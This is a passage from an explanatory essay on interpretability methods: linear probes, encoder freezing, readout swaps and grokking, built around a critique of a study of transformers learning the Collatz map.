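At step 18,000, just before accuracy in that run began to climb, the erasure lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points. By step 22,000 the drop was only 0.3 points, and at the end of training it was negligible. She inferred that the decoder relied at first on a simple signal for evenness and later on information spread over more directions.

The early loss is evidence that the decoder was already using evenness, which the probe had found, while the network still got most answers wrong. In three of four networks, a single attention head came to dominate the decoder's attention to the last input digit during the delay, which suggests the same. The network probably still lacked something other than evenness, and a probe for evenness cannot show whether the encoder had it.

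In the finished network, erasing everything that a linear probe used to identify the last digit reduced performance by at most 0.1 points, although the probe had been right 99.9 per cent of the time. The task cannot be done without the last digit, so the decoder must have recovered it from other directions or from small remnants that the erasure left behind. Only erasing the number's approximate size had a large effect, reducing performance by 14.1 points.

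### The probe target was already in the input

In base 8, the last digit alone determines whether a number is even, so the probe's 99.7 per cent at step 2,000 was slightly below what a classifier can get from the raw digits. The October version made this comparison for a harder property, the remainder when n is divided by 16. Linear probes recovered it perfectly both from the digits and from an encoder with random weights. The formula for the remainder explains why:

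n mod 16 = d₀ + 8 · (d₁ mod 2)

Here d₀ is the last digit and d₁ is the one before it. A linear classifier only has to add a contribution from each of the two digits.

This also changes the meaning of a result in the June version. One probe tested whether the second-to-last digit was odd, which is the only information that the remainder modulo 16 adds to the last digit. Its accuracy rose from 67.6 per cent at step 2,000 to about 96 per cent at step 130,000, and Gomezjurado Gonzalez took this to mean that the encoder learned coarse properties first and finer ones later. But the property was available in the input from the start. The rise shows that the trained encoder changed how it represented a digit it had received, which may have helped the decoder, but it doesn't show that the encoder worked out anything new about the number.

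The June version also made a similar claim about Pythia-1.4B, a language model trained on ordinary text. Before any training on the Collatz task, the model's exact-match accuracy was zero, but a probe at the position of the last input digit predicted the last digit of the correct answer perfectly. After 500 steps of training on the task, the model's accuracy nearly matched the probe's. Gomezjurado Gonzalez concluded that the arithmetic structure was present before fine-tuning and that fine-tuning only taught the model to read it out.

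A simpler explanation fits the scores. If n is odd, its last digit fixes the last digit of 3n + 1. If n is even, the last digit of n/2 has two possible values, depending on whether the second-to-last digit of n is odd. A probe that receives only the last digit should therefore be right on all the odd numbers and half the even ones:

½ · 1 + ½ · ½ = 0.75

The probe on Pythia's embeddings, which hold only the current digit, scored 0.755. To reach a perfect score, the model's layers only had to add information about the previous digit. Language models constantly do this with ordinary text, and it doesn't require having learned anything about the Collatz rule.

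Erasure in Pythia shows that the model came to use this information. At step 200, when the model's accuracy was 84.5 per cent, Gomezjurado Gonzalez removed the 15 directions that a probe used for the remainder modulo 16 at one early layer. Accuracy fell to 4.3 per cent, while removing 15 random directions lowered it by only 0.5 points. This is good evidence about where the model kept the last two digits, but not that it could do the arithmetic before training, since any method of solving the task needs those digits.

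### A harder target: the leading digit of the answer

The October version therefore also probed for the leading digit of the output, which is harder to predict from the raw input digits. It depends on both the first and last digits of the input. For example, 250 is even and gives 124, while 251 is odd and gives 774. A linear classifier on the digits can only add up a contribution from each one, so it cannot change how it treats the first digit based on whether the last is even or odd.

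| Probe reads from | Accuracy for the leading output digit |
|---|---|
| Raw digits | 0.607 |
| Random encoder | 0.852 |
| Encoder at step 2,000 | 0.939 |
| Encoder at step 160,000 | 0.995 |

Random layers alone account for much of the probe's success. But the probe's error rate fell from 14.8 per cent with the random encoder to 6.1 per cent with the encoder from step 2,000, when the network still got most answers wrong.

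These results support part of the first claim. Well before the outputs were right, training had made something relevant to the answer easier to decode, and the baselines don't account for that. But the leading digit is only one of up to five digits that the network has to get right. Even for that digit, the encoder had a good deal left to learn after step 2,000, since the rise in probe accuracy from 0.939 to 0.995 removed more than nine tenths of the remaining errors.

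### The frozen encoder came from the end of training

A separate problem with the freezing experiments was that they used the encoder from a network that had finished training, while the claim was about the encoder at step 2,000. If a fresh decoder learns quickly on the finished encoder, that shows the encoder was useful at the end of training, which nobody doubted, but it doesn't show how useful the encoder was near the beginning.

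The speed-up even gave some reason to doubt the claim. A fresh decoder on the finished encoder needed only 24,000 steps to reach 70 per cent accuracy. In the network trained from scratch, the decoder took another 64,000 steps after step 2,000 to get there. If the encoder already had everything the decoder needed by step 2,000, it is hard to see why the first decoder took so much longer. The encoder may keep changing during ordinary training, so that the decoder must keep adjusting to it. The experiment could not rule that out, but it gave no reason to prefer it to the simpler explanation that the encoder was still learning.

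The rewind result became less impressive with repetition. In the June version, five fresh decoders on the finished encoder averaged 97.8 per cent, and the network trained jointly for comparison reached 96.9 per cent, so the lead of 11.5 points had shrunk to about 1. Gomezjurado Gonzalez also repeated the experiments with two other random selections of training data:

| Set-up | First selection (%) | Second selection (%) |
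|---|---|---|
| Fresh decoder, frozen finished encoder | 54.4 | 93.6 |
| Rewound decoder, frozen finished encoder | 62.0 | 95.9 |
| Everything trained from scratch | 94.4 | 96.4 |

After 200,000 steps, training from scratch had done best on both. The decoder improved faster early on with the frozen encoder, as the first version reported, but it did not reliably perform better by the end.

To test the claim directly, a researcher has to freeze the encoder at different stages of training and give each one a fresh decoder. For an encoder E_t saved at step t, let

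A(t) = held-out accuracy of a fresh decoder trained on frozen E_t

If the encoder was ready at step 2,000, A(2,000) should be about as high as A at the end of training. In the October version's experiment, A was 0.303 for the encoder from step 2,000 and rose over successive checkpoints to 0.935 for the one from step 500,000. By this measure, most of what made the encoder useful to a new decoder came after step 2,000, when it was already ready according to the first version.

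The score of 0.303 is also close to the 27 per cent that a fresh decoder reached on a random encoder with 1,000 training integers. So at step 2,000, the leading digit of the answer was easier to decode from the encoder than from a random one, but the encoder was hardly any more useful for learning the whole task. A probe can detect early learning in an encoder long before that learning much helps a decoder that needs every digit.

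The June version had already reported a shorter series of this kind, with the opposite conclusion. Fresh decoders on the encoders from steps 2,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 50,000 reached between 65 and 80 per cent, and the later encoders gave no meaningful improvement. Gomezjurado Gonzalez concluded that the encoder from step 2,000 was as good a starting point as the one from step 50,000.

But the finished encoder had given 97.8 per cent in the same version. Unless the set-ups differed in some other way, the encoder must have improved a lot after step 50,000, and the series stopped too early to show it. The comparison also lacked a random encoder. If a decoder could have reached 65 per cent on random weights, the flat series would only have shown that the first 50,000 steps added little.

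### How many different numbers did the network see?

The two series also differ at step 2,000, where fresh decoders on the encoder from that step scored at least 65 per cent in June and 30.3 per cent in October. The two versions describe the decoders' training data differently, so these scores may not be comparable.

According to the June version, each training step drew 1,000 samples from the integers between 1 and 10,000. If these were new draws every time, the network would soon have seen nearly everything available to it. After 100 steps, the chance that a given integer had never come up would be

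(1 − 1/10,000)^100,000 ≈ e⁻¹⁰

or about 1 in 22,000. The October version instead describes the encoder as coming from a network that trained for 500,000 steps on a fixed set of 1,000 integers. That is a much harder setting for generalisation, because the network sees the same few examples over and over.

Other details in the June version suggest that it also used a fixed set, at least in some runs. It gives the usual batch size (the number of examples per training step) as 512, which doesn't fit with 1,000 samples per step. It also says a network in base 2 had memorised "its 1,000 training examples". With batches of 512, 500,000 steps on 1,000 integers would show the network each integer about 256,000 times.

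The long delay supports the same conclusion, because the October version found that the delay appears only when the training set has few distinct integers. Still, the descriptions are not detailed enough to compare the 65 per cent and the 30.3 per cent directly. If the June decoders were trained on more distinct numbers, they may have learned more and so made up for a poor encoder.

The October version varied the number of training integers to show how strong this effect can be. With 1,000 integers, a fresh decoder reached 96 per cent on the trained encoder and 27 per cent on the random one. With 50,000, the random encoder was enough for the decoder to succeed. Since 50,000 different integers cannot fit in the June version's range of 1 to 10,000, this experiment also included larger numbers.

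Training the encoder hardly mattered with 50,000 integers but mattered a great deal with 1,000, so running the experiment at only one of these sizes could have led to the wrong general conclusion. With 50,000 examples, a decoder can presumably learn to handle the carries even from random representations, but with 1,000 it can fit them all without finding a rule that works on other numbers, unless the encoder has already done much of the computation.

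The trained encoder had therefore learned something, in the sense that a new decoder could reuse it with little data. In a checkpoint experiment, if there is enough data for a new decoder to work well even with a random encoder, it may also work well with an encoder from any stage of training. Similar scores across checkpoints would then be little evidence of when the encoder learned.

The task comes from *Transformers know more than they can tell* (Charton and Narayanan, 2025), which used far more data. That study trained transformers on about 300 million examples, drawn from the odd numbers up to a trillion, so hardly any number came up twice. Its networks had to predict a more distant term of the sequence, found by applying (3n + 1)/2 to an odd number until the result is even, then halving until it is odd again. From 173, this gives 260, 130 and 65.

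Accuracy ranged from 99.7 per cent in bases 24 and 32 down to 25 per cent in base 3. But in more than 90 per cent of the failures, the network had done the right arithmetic with the wrong number of repetitions. Charton and Narayanan could tell from the wrong answers, without a probe or a frozen component, that the network had learned much more than its accuracy indicated. They could also tell which part of the calculation was missing, whereas the explanation that "the decoder cannot yet use it" identified a component but not what that component had failed to learn.

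### Transfer between tasks and bases

Two more freezing experiments in the June version seemed to show that the encoder had learned generally useful arithmetic, but both lacked a baseline that would have made them much easier to interpret.

Gomezjurado Gonzalez froze an encoder trained on the Collatz task and trained a new decoder to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. This network reached 63.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 72.6 per cent for one trained on the divisor task from scratch. When she instead froze an encoder trained on the divisor task and trained a new decoder for Collatz, accuracy was only 9.5 per cent. She interpreted the difference as a sign that Collatz training produces broadly usable features and divisor training does not.

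The transferred encoder's 63.2 per cent is only about 2 points above what a decoder would score by ignoring its input and always answering 1. The two numbers were random integers from 1 to 1,000, and about 61 per cent of such pairs have no common factor above 1 (the limit for large ranges is 6/π², or 0.608). The low score in the other direction may mean that training on divisors makes an encoder unsuitable for Collatz, but without a random encoder for comparison, it is impossible to say how much of the loss came from that training and how much from freezing.

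The second experiment moved an encoder from base 24, where the network does very well, to base 2, where it does badly. Across six random seeds, fresh decoders on the frozen base-24 encoder averaged 75.1 per cent after 300,000 steps, while networks trained from scratch in base 2 averaged 36.5 per cent. The transferred encoder did better on every seed.

The cause of the frozen encoder's advantage is less certain. In another base 2 run, a network trained from scratch reached 56 per cent accuracy at step 16,000, then collapsed to zero. At the same time, its encoder's representations went from varying along about five directions to varying along one. A frozen encoder cannot collapse in this way, so some of its advantage could come from being fixed. Measuring how much would require a run with a frozen random encoder.

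### What the revised paper explains instead

The first version attributed the differences between bases to the decoder, on the theory that some bases make the encoder's information easier to read out. The October version explains them by how carries work in each base, which doesn't require identifying the component that has difficulty with carries.

When a network computes 3n + 1 in base b, the carry out of a digit d is

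⌊(3d + c) / b⌋

where c is the carry coming in, which is 0, 1 or 2. In base 8, a middle digit of 5 gives 15, 16 or 17, depending on c. The first produces a carry of 1 and the other two a carry of 2, so the network has to know what happened further to the right. A digit of 2 has the same problem. The number 255 consists entirely of such digits, which is why changing its last digit affected the whole answer.

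If the base b is a multiple of 3, the carry from a digit d depends only on d, because 3d, 3d + 1 and 3d + 2 always fall between the same two multiples of b. If b is even, halving needs only neighbouring digits, so both branches of the Collatz rule are local in a base divisible by 6. Gomezjurado Gonzalez used this to predict which bases would be easier before training the networks, and found that a transformer needs several times fewer training integers when the carry depends only on the current digit. The pattern also held for a second Collatz rule, for integer division, for a transformer without a separate encoder and for networks of three sizes.

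The accuracies in the June version mostly agree. Bases 6, 12, 18 and 24 all reached more than 99 per cent, and base 8 reached 97.3 per cent. Bases 36 and 48 are also divisible by 6 but scored only 97.1 and 93.7 per cent, perhaps because they have so many different digits that each appears less often in a small training set.

The decoder may still have been responsible for part of the delay. Even with a finished encoder, it needed 24,000 steps to reach 70 per cent. But a larger decoder did not reliably help. In the June version, a decoder with one layer reached 80 per cent on odd numbers at step 44,000, while one with four layers took until step 102,000 and finished only about 1 point higher. Other researchers have looked for the source of such delays by changing the encoder's starting point instead. In *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, Howe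 (2026) built different kinds of structure into a small transformer before it learned modular addition.

The series of encoder checkpoints is the strongest evidence against the first conclusion, but Gomezjurado Gonzalez ran it with only one random seed. When she changed the training data in earlier experiments, the accuracy of a fresh decoder on the finished encoder varied between 54.4 and 93.6 per cent. The rise across the checkpoints, from 30.3 to 93.5 per cent, is larger than that variation, so the overall trend is probably real, but small differences between neighbouring checkpoints mean little. It is also unclear from the series whether the encoder from step 2,000 was any better for a new decoder than a random encoder, because their scores differ by only about 3 points.

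She also used only one learning rate. A rate that suits a finished encoder's representations may be wrong for those of an early or random encoder, whose values can have a very different scale. The low score at step 2,000 could therefore be partly due to poor training of the fresh decoder, which may have missed information the early encoder held. To find out, she would have to repeat the series with several learning rates and seeds, and include a frozen random encoder under each setting.

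## Can a network encode something before its outputs show it?

A network can encode something before its outputs show it. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) could decode from a large language model, early in its training, whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, while the model's own choice of verb was no better than chance. It is harder to establish what held the outputs back, a question that also arises for the Collatz network. One explanation is that the representation and the readout are learned at different speeds, but studies differ on which is faster. The readout seems to lag behind the representation in language models, whereas in grokking it may fit the training examples before the representation is good enough to generalise.

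### Availability and native expression

A language model's readout has a list of weights w_v for each word v. The model scores the word by combining these weights with its last representation, h:

ℓ_v = h·w_v

After "The keys to the cabinet", the model gives "are" a higher probability than "is" if h·(w_are − w_is) is positive. A linear probe for subject number also computes a weighted sum of the entries of h, but its weights are trained on the labels "singular" and "plural". The probe can succeed while the model fails if h separates singular from plural along a direction that w_are − w_is is not yet aligned with.

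He et al. took two measurements at checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, a model with 6.9 billion weights that was trained for 143,000 steps. **Availability** is the probe's accuracy. **Native expression** is the share of prompts for which the model scores the right answer above one chosen wrong answer. Guessing gives 50 per cent on both.

The simplest test combined 20 nouns, each in singular and plural, with eight phrases such as "to the cabinet". A harder test also varied whether the second noun was singular or plural, so detecting a plural anywhere in the prompt was not enough. In a third, the network had to choose "herself" or "himself" to match a name.

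| Task | Probe, step 0 | Probe, step 512 | Model, step 512 | Probe, step 2,000 | Model, step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb, second noun always singular | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Verb, second noun varies | 0.43 | 0.95 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| "Herself" or "himself" | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

At step 512, less than 0.4 per cent of the way through training, a probe could detect subject number, but the model's choices did not yet reflect it. The choices had improved by step 1,000, the next checkpoint in this series, so the gap may have lasted only a few hundred steps. For "herself" and "himself", the probe and the model improved at almost the same time.

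The step-0 column is a random-network baseline, and it rules out the possibility that random layers had already made subject number easy to decode. He and colleagues also fitted probes to the words of the prompt alone. These stayed near chance, partly because both forms of each noun were kept on the same side of the split between training and test prompts. A probe that had only learned that "keys" is plural could not use that to classify a new noun. The probe on the model did well because training had given the representations of different plural nouns something in common.

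The same controls undermine a more dramatic result, which looks like evidence of knowledge that a model fails to express. Asked "Which is greater, 64 or 84?", the finished model chose the right number 63 per cent of the time, while a probe identified the greater number almost perfectly. But across three number tasks, the probe had already scored between 0.86 and 0.89 at step 0. The probe had seen the individual numbers in the test pairs during its own training, so it could learn a rough size for each number and compare the two, even though the pairs themselves were new. He and colleagues conclude that these tasks do not show that the model encodes the comparison.

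### Swapping readouts between checkpoints

A gap between probe and model does not show that the readout is at fault. Between two checkpoints, the score of a word changes by

Δℓ_v = Δh·w_v + h·Δw_v + Δh·Δw_v

The first term comes from the representation, the second from the readout and the third from both changing together. To isolate the second, He and colleagues used a **readout swap**. They took the representation from one checkpoint, t, and scored it with the readout from another, s:

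ℓ_v = h⁽ᵗ⁾·w_v⁽ˢ⁾

If a later readout performs better on the same representation, the representation already contained the information in a usable form, but the original readout had not yet learned to use it.

In the smaller Pythia-1B, the readout from step 1,000 reduced the loss for next-word prediction by 1.50 nats on representations from step 256 and by 0.15 nats on those from step 512. A nat is a unit of loss based on natural logarithms, and a reduction of 1.50 nats multiplies the probability of the correct next word by about 4.5 on average.

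However, the test text was Wikipedia in nine languages, and only 2.3 per cent of the predictions were on English text, although Pythia was trained mostly on English. For English representations from step 256, the best swap gained only 0.05 nats, and the readout from step 1,000 made predictions 0.73 nats worse. The lag was much larger in languages that were rare in the training data. Perhaps a word's readout weights become useful only after the word has occurred often enough in training.

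Swapping readouts did not close the gap for subject number. At step 512, Pythia-6.9B got verbs right no more often than chance, whichever other intermediate checkpoint the readout came from. If the readout alone had been the problem, one of the later ones should have worked. Either the representation also still had to change, or its coordinates shifted during training, so that later readouts relied on directions that the early representations did not use for subject number.

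Differences in coordinates can also inflate the gain from swapping readouts. On representations from step 1,000 of Pythia-1B, replacing the original readout with the final one raised accuracy on verbs from 80.0 to 92.5 per cent. When He and colleagues rotated the final readout to match the original as closely as possible, accuracy fell to 56.6 per cent. Some of the next-word gains survived this kind of rotation, so they are better evidence that the readout lagged behind the representations.

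### Changing how fast the readout learns

The readout was changing at this stage. He and colleagues trained probes on the readout weights of Pythia-160M. Each probe took a word's weights as input and predicted whether the word belonged to a particular category, such as nouns for animals. Median accuracy over 35 categories rose from 0.50 at the start of training to 0.87 at the end, and all 35 had become decodable by step 1,000.

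One experiment tested whether the speed at which the readout learns affects the gap. It trained small models with 31 million weights from the same random start, on the same text in the same order. Three of the runs differed only in m, a multiplier on the readout's learning rate.

The verb test was not the natural choice for models this small, so the probe predicted which of four frequency classes, from rare to common, the next word belonged to. Native expression was the accuracy of the model's own top choice on the same four classes.

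| Multiplier m | Loss at step 128, compared with m = 1 (nats) | Gap closed by | Largest gain from a later readout at step 256 (nats) | Final loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | +0.88 | step 2,048 | 0.91 | 3.41 |
| 1 | 0 | step 1,024 | at most 0.05 | 3.38 |
| 4 | −1.20 | step 1,024 | none | 3.37 |

The slower the readout learned, the larger the gap at steps 256 and 512. A fourth run, with the usual multiplier but half the usual warm-up (the opening phase in which the learning rate rises from zero), had a somewhat smaller early gap than the standard run. The models differed greatly at step 128, but the final losses of all four runs were within 0.06 nats of one another, so the early differences were almost no help in predicting the final losses.

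Freezing the readout is the limiting case of this experiment, where m is zero. The gap might still close, because the representation can adjust to a random readout.

Changing m also changes the representations, even though the encoder's learning rate stays the same. The encoder's gradient passes back through the readout, so the runs' encoders begin to differ as soon as their readouts do. The smaller gap with a fast readout may therefore be partly due to different representations. The swap helps because it holds the representation fixed. In the slowest run, representations from step 256 worked much better with the readout from step 512 than with their own, while in the fastest run each representation worked best with its own readout.

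The evidence comes from one run per setting, in models whose readout holds about 42 per cent of the weights, compared with about 10 per cent in Pythia-1B. The probe was also an imperfect standard, because the models' own readouts outperformed it from step 2,048. The ranking of the runs by gap size is therefore more informative than the size of the gap itself.

### Late feature learning in grokking

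In the language models, the gap lasted for a small fraction of training, but in grokking, the delay before generalisation can take up most of the run. In the best-known theory of this delay, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, 2023) propose that the network first fits the training examples with the features it started with and learns better features only later.

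The first phase is called lazy training. While the weights w stay close to their starting values w₀, the network behaves approximately like

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇_w f(w₀, x)·(w − w₀)

The gradient at the start of training, ∇_w f(w₀, x), gives a fixed list of features of the input, and training only adjusts their coefficients. This is close to fitting a linear probe to a random network, except that every weight can change a little. In the second phase, called rich training, the features themselves change.

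Freezing a layer can impose the first phase, lazy training. According to *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025), a two-layer network with a non-linear step trains lazily if only its last layer can change, but it can learn features if only its first layer is trained.

Kumar and colleagues controlled how lazy a network was by multiplying its output by a number α. If α is large, tiny changes to the weights are enough to fit the training examples, so the features barely move. They tested this on a network with N hidden units and a simple target:

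f(x) = (α/N) Σ_i φ(w_i·x), with φ(h) = h + (ε/2)h², and y = ½(β·x)²

The target depends on the input along only one direction, β. If the input has D dimensions, a network with fixed features needs a number of examples proportional to D² to learn this target, while one that can turn its weights towards β needs only about D. When the amount of data was between these two, the network first fitted its training examples with poor features, and its error on new inputs fell only later, when its weights lined up with β. Raising α lengthened this delay, and lowering α removed it.

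The toy network averages its hidden units, so it has no readout to train, yet it still grokked. A slow or overfitted readout is therefore not necessary for grokking, although it could contribute in networks with a trained readout.

The theory also explains results outside the toy network. Lowering α removed grokking in a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition and in a network trained on handwritten digits. In some of the experiments, the total size of the weights grew as the network generalised, which contradicts earlier theories that attributed grokking to shrinking weights. Other researchers have widely adopted the account. *Do Mice Grok?* (2024) used it to interpret learning in the sensory cortex of overtrained mice, and *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) presented it as the theoretical description of grokking.

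### Evidence that representations change earlier

*Two Speeds of Learning* disputes the idea that features barely change before generalisation begins. It splits each network into an encoder and a linear readout and measures them separately. One measure is the difference between the network's accuracy and that of a new linear probe fitted to the same training examples. If the probe does better on new inputs, the representation supports better answers than the network's readout gives. Last-layer retraining relies on the same logic, but the probe needs no new or rebalanced data.

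The other main measure is the **critical dimension**. The representations of all inputs with the same label form a cloud of points. Experimenters project two of these clouds onto a few randomly chosen dimensions and check whether a flat boundary can still separate them. The critical dimension is roughly the number of dimensions needed to separate them half the time. It is low only if many directions separate the clouds, so it can reveal improvement that a probe's accuracy misses, since that accuracy depends on the best direction the probe can find.

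The experimenters tracked this number in three tasks: addition modulo 113, combining two reorderings of five objects, and sparse parity, where the answer depends on three unidentified bits out of 40. They trained an ordinary feed-forward network and a transformer on each. The critical dimension fell gradually. If features changed only late, it should have stayed level until accuracy on new inputs began to rise, and then dropped. On training inputs, about 20 to 80 per cent of the total fall came before that point, and on test inputs about 5 to 50 per cent.

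The figures for test inputs are more relevant because a network can pull together the representations of training inputs that share a label by memorising them, which would lower the critical dimension without any progress towards a general rule. A 50 per cent fall on test inputs is clear evidence against fixed features, but a 5 per cent fall is close to what the late-learning account predicts. The parity transformer also grokked in only one of three runs.

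The paper's second claim is that the readout adapts too closely to the training examples during the delay. Its evidence is a measure of how strongly inputs with the same label resemble each other in the representation. Before generalisation, this measure was much higher for training inputs than for test inputs, and the difference was far smaller in networks that did not grok. In idealised conditions, the measure gives how fast a new readout would start learning. But it is calculated only from the representations and labels, not from the readout's actual weights. The result is equally good evidence that the encoder had organised the training inputs before new ones, so it does not distinguish a fast readout from a slow encoder.

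Kumar and colleagues showed that changing how quickly features can be learned changes the length of the delay, and *Two Speeds of Learning* showed that in several tasks the network is already learning features during the delay. The two accounts are compatible if features change slowly from the start and the scale of the output determines how slowly. The later measurements count against the strict view that a network's features stay fixed until it suddenly begins to generalise. *Two Speeds of Learning* cites an earlier study by Zheng and colleagues, which found that the gradient features in Kumar's theory also change before generalisation.

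### A faulty training recipe

The handwritten-digit example shows why measuring the two parts separately helps. To make a network grok on this easy task, earlier researchers enlarged its starting weights and trained it on 1,000 of the 60,000 available images. The network eventually reached about 80 per cent accuracy on new images. *Two Speeds of Learning* notes that a support vector machine, a much simpler classifier, can reach nearly 98 per cent, though presumably with far more than 1,000 training images.

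During the delay, the probe's accuracy fell and the critical dimension rose, so the representation was getting worse. The gap between training and test accuracy was also much larger for the network than for the probe, which suggests that the network's readout had overfitted. The late improvement was therefore at least partly a recovery from damage done earlier in training. With normal-sized starting weights and 10,000 images, the damage and the delay disappeared.

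That control changed two things at once, so it does not show which caused the problem. Kumar and colleagues had removed the delay by lowering α alone, without changing the starting weights, which suggests that the scale of the outputs was the cause. Their account explains how this setup produces a delay. The falling probe score shows that the features were also changing during the delay, which is a reason not to treat this example as typical of how networks come to generalise.

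### Altering the representation directly

Measurements taken during training cannot show that a better representation causes generalisation. Howe tested whether it does by adding a second loss to a one-layer transformer learning addition modulo 97. The extra loss pulled inputs in the same group together in the representation and pushed different groups apart. Some runs grouped pairs of numbers by their sum, which is the correct answer, some by their difference, and some at random.

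| Extra loss | Runs that generalised within 50,000 passes through the data |
|---|---|
| None | 10 of 10 |
| Groups by sum | 22 of 30 |
| Groups by difference | 14 of 15 |
| Random groups | 0 of 20 |
| None, but weights rescaled to match the size in the "sum" runs | 0 of 15 |

Random groups prevented generalisation, so what the representation encodes matters. Using the difference between two numbers did little harm, although it is the wrong answer. Howe's explanation is that sums and differences modulo 97 can both be built from the same periodic features of the individual numbers. The last row shows that larger weights alone do not explain the effect of the extra loss.

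Howe concludes that the delay in grokking is the time needed to form the right structure, but the results support this less well. Without the extra loss, every run generalised, after a median of 19,950 passes. Supplying the correct groups made generalisation less reliable, and even at the most effective strength it shortened the time to generalise by a median of only 20 per cent. The random groups also slowed learning of the training examples, so they may have blocked generalisation because the network had to memorise them.

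A companion paper, *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?* (2026), gives stronger evidence. With the correct groups applied only during the first 2,000 passes, all ten runs generalised, sooner by a median factor of 2.7. An extra loss that used no answers, only the fact that the order of the two numbers doesn't matter, did equally well in all 15 runs. Early changes to the representation can therefore shorten the delay before a network generalises. This fits gradual learning, but it doesn't refute Kumar and colleagues, who had also found that a network groks sooner if its early features suit the task.

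### Transplanting components

In *Beyond Embedding Transfer*, Jia (2026) instead moved components between networks. The donor was a one-layer transformer that had already grokked a + b modulo 113, and the recipient had to learn 2a + b. Jia copied different parts of the donor into the recipient, then trained the whole recipient. In the table, "middle block" means the attention and feed-forward layers.

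| Parts copied from the donor | Runs that reached 90 per cent | Mean steps needed (runs stopped at 30,000) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 12 | 27,950 |
| Middle block | 0 of 12 | 30,000 |
| Embeddings | 12 of 12 | 4,221 |
| Readout | 12 of 12 | 2,596 |
| Embeddings and readout | 12 of 12 | 1,675 |
| Middle block and readout | 12 of 12 | 1,158 |
| Everything | 12 of 12 | 1,058 |

Supplying a good readout helped more than supplying any other single component. This suggests that the readout is not simply the part that learns quickly, since supplying such a part should save little time. It may help because a readout that already arranges the 113 possible answers well gives the encoder useful corrections from the first step. The middle block was useless alone but valuable alongside the readout, as expected if the two had co-adapted. The ranking also depends on the design. In two-layer networks,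 copying everything except the donor's embeddings lowered average test accuracy over the first 5,000 steps by about 90 points.

Jia also used a new readout to find which part of a network had failed when it stopped generalising. After copying every component into two-layer networks, Jia continued training at the full learning rate, and accuracy fell from 97.8 to 19.2 per cent. A new readout fitted to the frozen representations reached only 50.3 per cent, compared with 99.1 before the fall. Restoring the middle blocks to their earlier weights brought accuracy back to 65.5 per cent, while restoring the embeddings and readout left it at 11.9, so most of the damage was in the blocks. In one-layer networks, a new readout fitted at the low point still reached 90.9 per cent, so most of what the network needed was still linearly decodable.

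## When does a failed test show that something has not been learned?

A failed test is good evidence that a network has not learned something only if the test would probably have succeeded had the network learned it. A successful probe proves that a property is decodable, since its weights decode it, but a failed probe shows only that one kind of classifier, fitted to one set of labels at one place in the network, did not find the property. Likewise, when a fresh decoder fails on a frozen encoder, another decoder might still succeed. Belinkov quotes two early probing studies that took low accuracy as a sign that the representation lacked the property, though one added that the property might be there in a form of little use.

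### A property that no linear probe can find

Suppose a representation consists of two values, x₁ and x₂, each either 1 or −1, and the label y is their product. This is the exclusive-or problem. Telling whether a two-digit base-7 number is even has the same form, if each value stands for one digit and is 1 when that digit is even and −1 when it is odd.

| x₁ | x₂ | y = x₁x₂ | x₁ + x₂ − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
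| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | −3 |

A linear probe predicts the label from the sign of s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. If it gets every case right, s is positive in the top and bottom rows. Those two scores add up to 2b, so b must be positive. But s must also be negative in the two middle rows, whose scores add up to 2b as well, so b must be negative. Since b can't be both, no linear probe can get more than three of the four cases right. The last column shows one that gets three.

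A fitted probe will usually do even worse. If the four cases are equally common, neither x₁ nor x₂ is correlated with the label. Logistic regression then minimises its loss by setting w₁, w₂ and b to zero, which gives every case a probability of one half. The probe performs at chance even though the representation determines the label exactly. If the representation also contained x₃ = x₁x₂, a probe could predict the label perfectly from that value.

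The low score shows that the network has not yet combined the two digits into a single value for evenness. But the next layer could do that in one non-linear step, so the score doesn't show that the network lacks the information or cannot use it.

### Other causes of a low score

A probe may fail because it is in the wrong place. Given a number in base 8, the number-reading network's encoder might record evenness only in the last digit's vector, so a probe on the first digit's vector would fail.

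Averaging the encoder's vectors over positions avoids having to choose one position to probe, but it can remove the information the probe is testing for. In base 8, 25 is odd and 52 is even. If the encoder's vector for a digit did not depend on its position or its neighbours, both numbers would have the same average. Even when the vectors do record position, a signal at only one of m positions is divided by m in the average.

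A probe can also score low because it had too few labelled examples to learn from. This happened in Pimentel and colleagues' experiments, where BERT's vectors seemed less informative than fastText's.

A probe can read only what the network computes for a given input, so it may miss knowledge that is stored in the weights but doesn't appear in that computation. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) give the example of RMU, a method that disrupts a language model's activations on dangerous topics. Probes on the treated models score poorly, but people can still extract the information with cleverly written prompts.

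### What a non-linear probe gains and gives up

A probe with a hidden layer can compute x₁x₂ and solve the exclusive-or problem. If it also fails, the evidence that the property is missing is stronger but still not conclusive. Its loss is not convex, so training may have failed, or the network may encode the property in a way that is too complex even for this probe. Similarly, if the label is the product of three values, a logistic regression given those values and all their pairwise products still performs at chance.

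Success with a non-linear probe is weaker evidence than success with a linear one, because the probe might compute the property itself. For example, given the separate digits of a base 7 number, it might work out whether the number is even. Non-linear probes also tend to have lower selectivity. Their failures, however, are more informative than those of linear probes. Belinkov describes a proposal to report accuracy for a range of probes from simple to complex, which shows how much computation a probe needs to detect the property. He also describes a probe that switches off some of the network's own weights instead of adding a classifier with a hidden layer, and achieves higher accuracy for its complexity.

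### When probing and fine-tuning disagree

In *Multi-Granularity 3D Kidney Lesion Characterization from CT Volumes*, Liang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested SuPreM, an encoder trained to outline organs in 9,200 abdominal scans. They froze the encoder, averaged its activations over the scan at each of five depths, and fitted a logistic regression to predict whether a kidney was abnormal. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random abnormal kidney above a random normal one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best probe reached 0.605, while fine-tuning the whole network gave 0.840. Liang and colleagues concluded that much of the encoder's useful signal becomes available only through fine-tuning.

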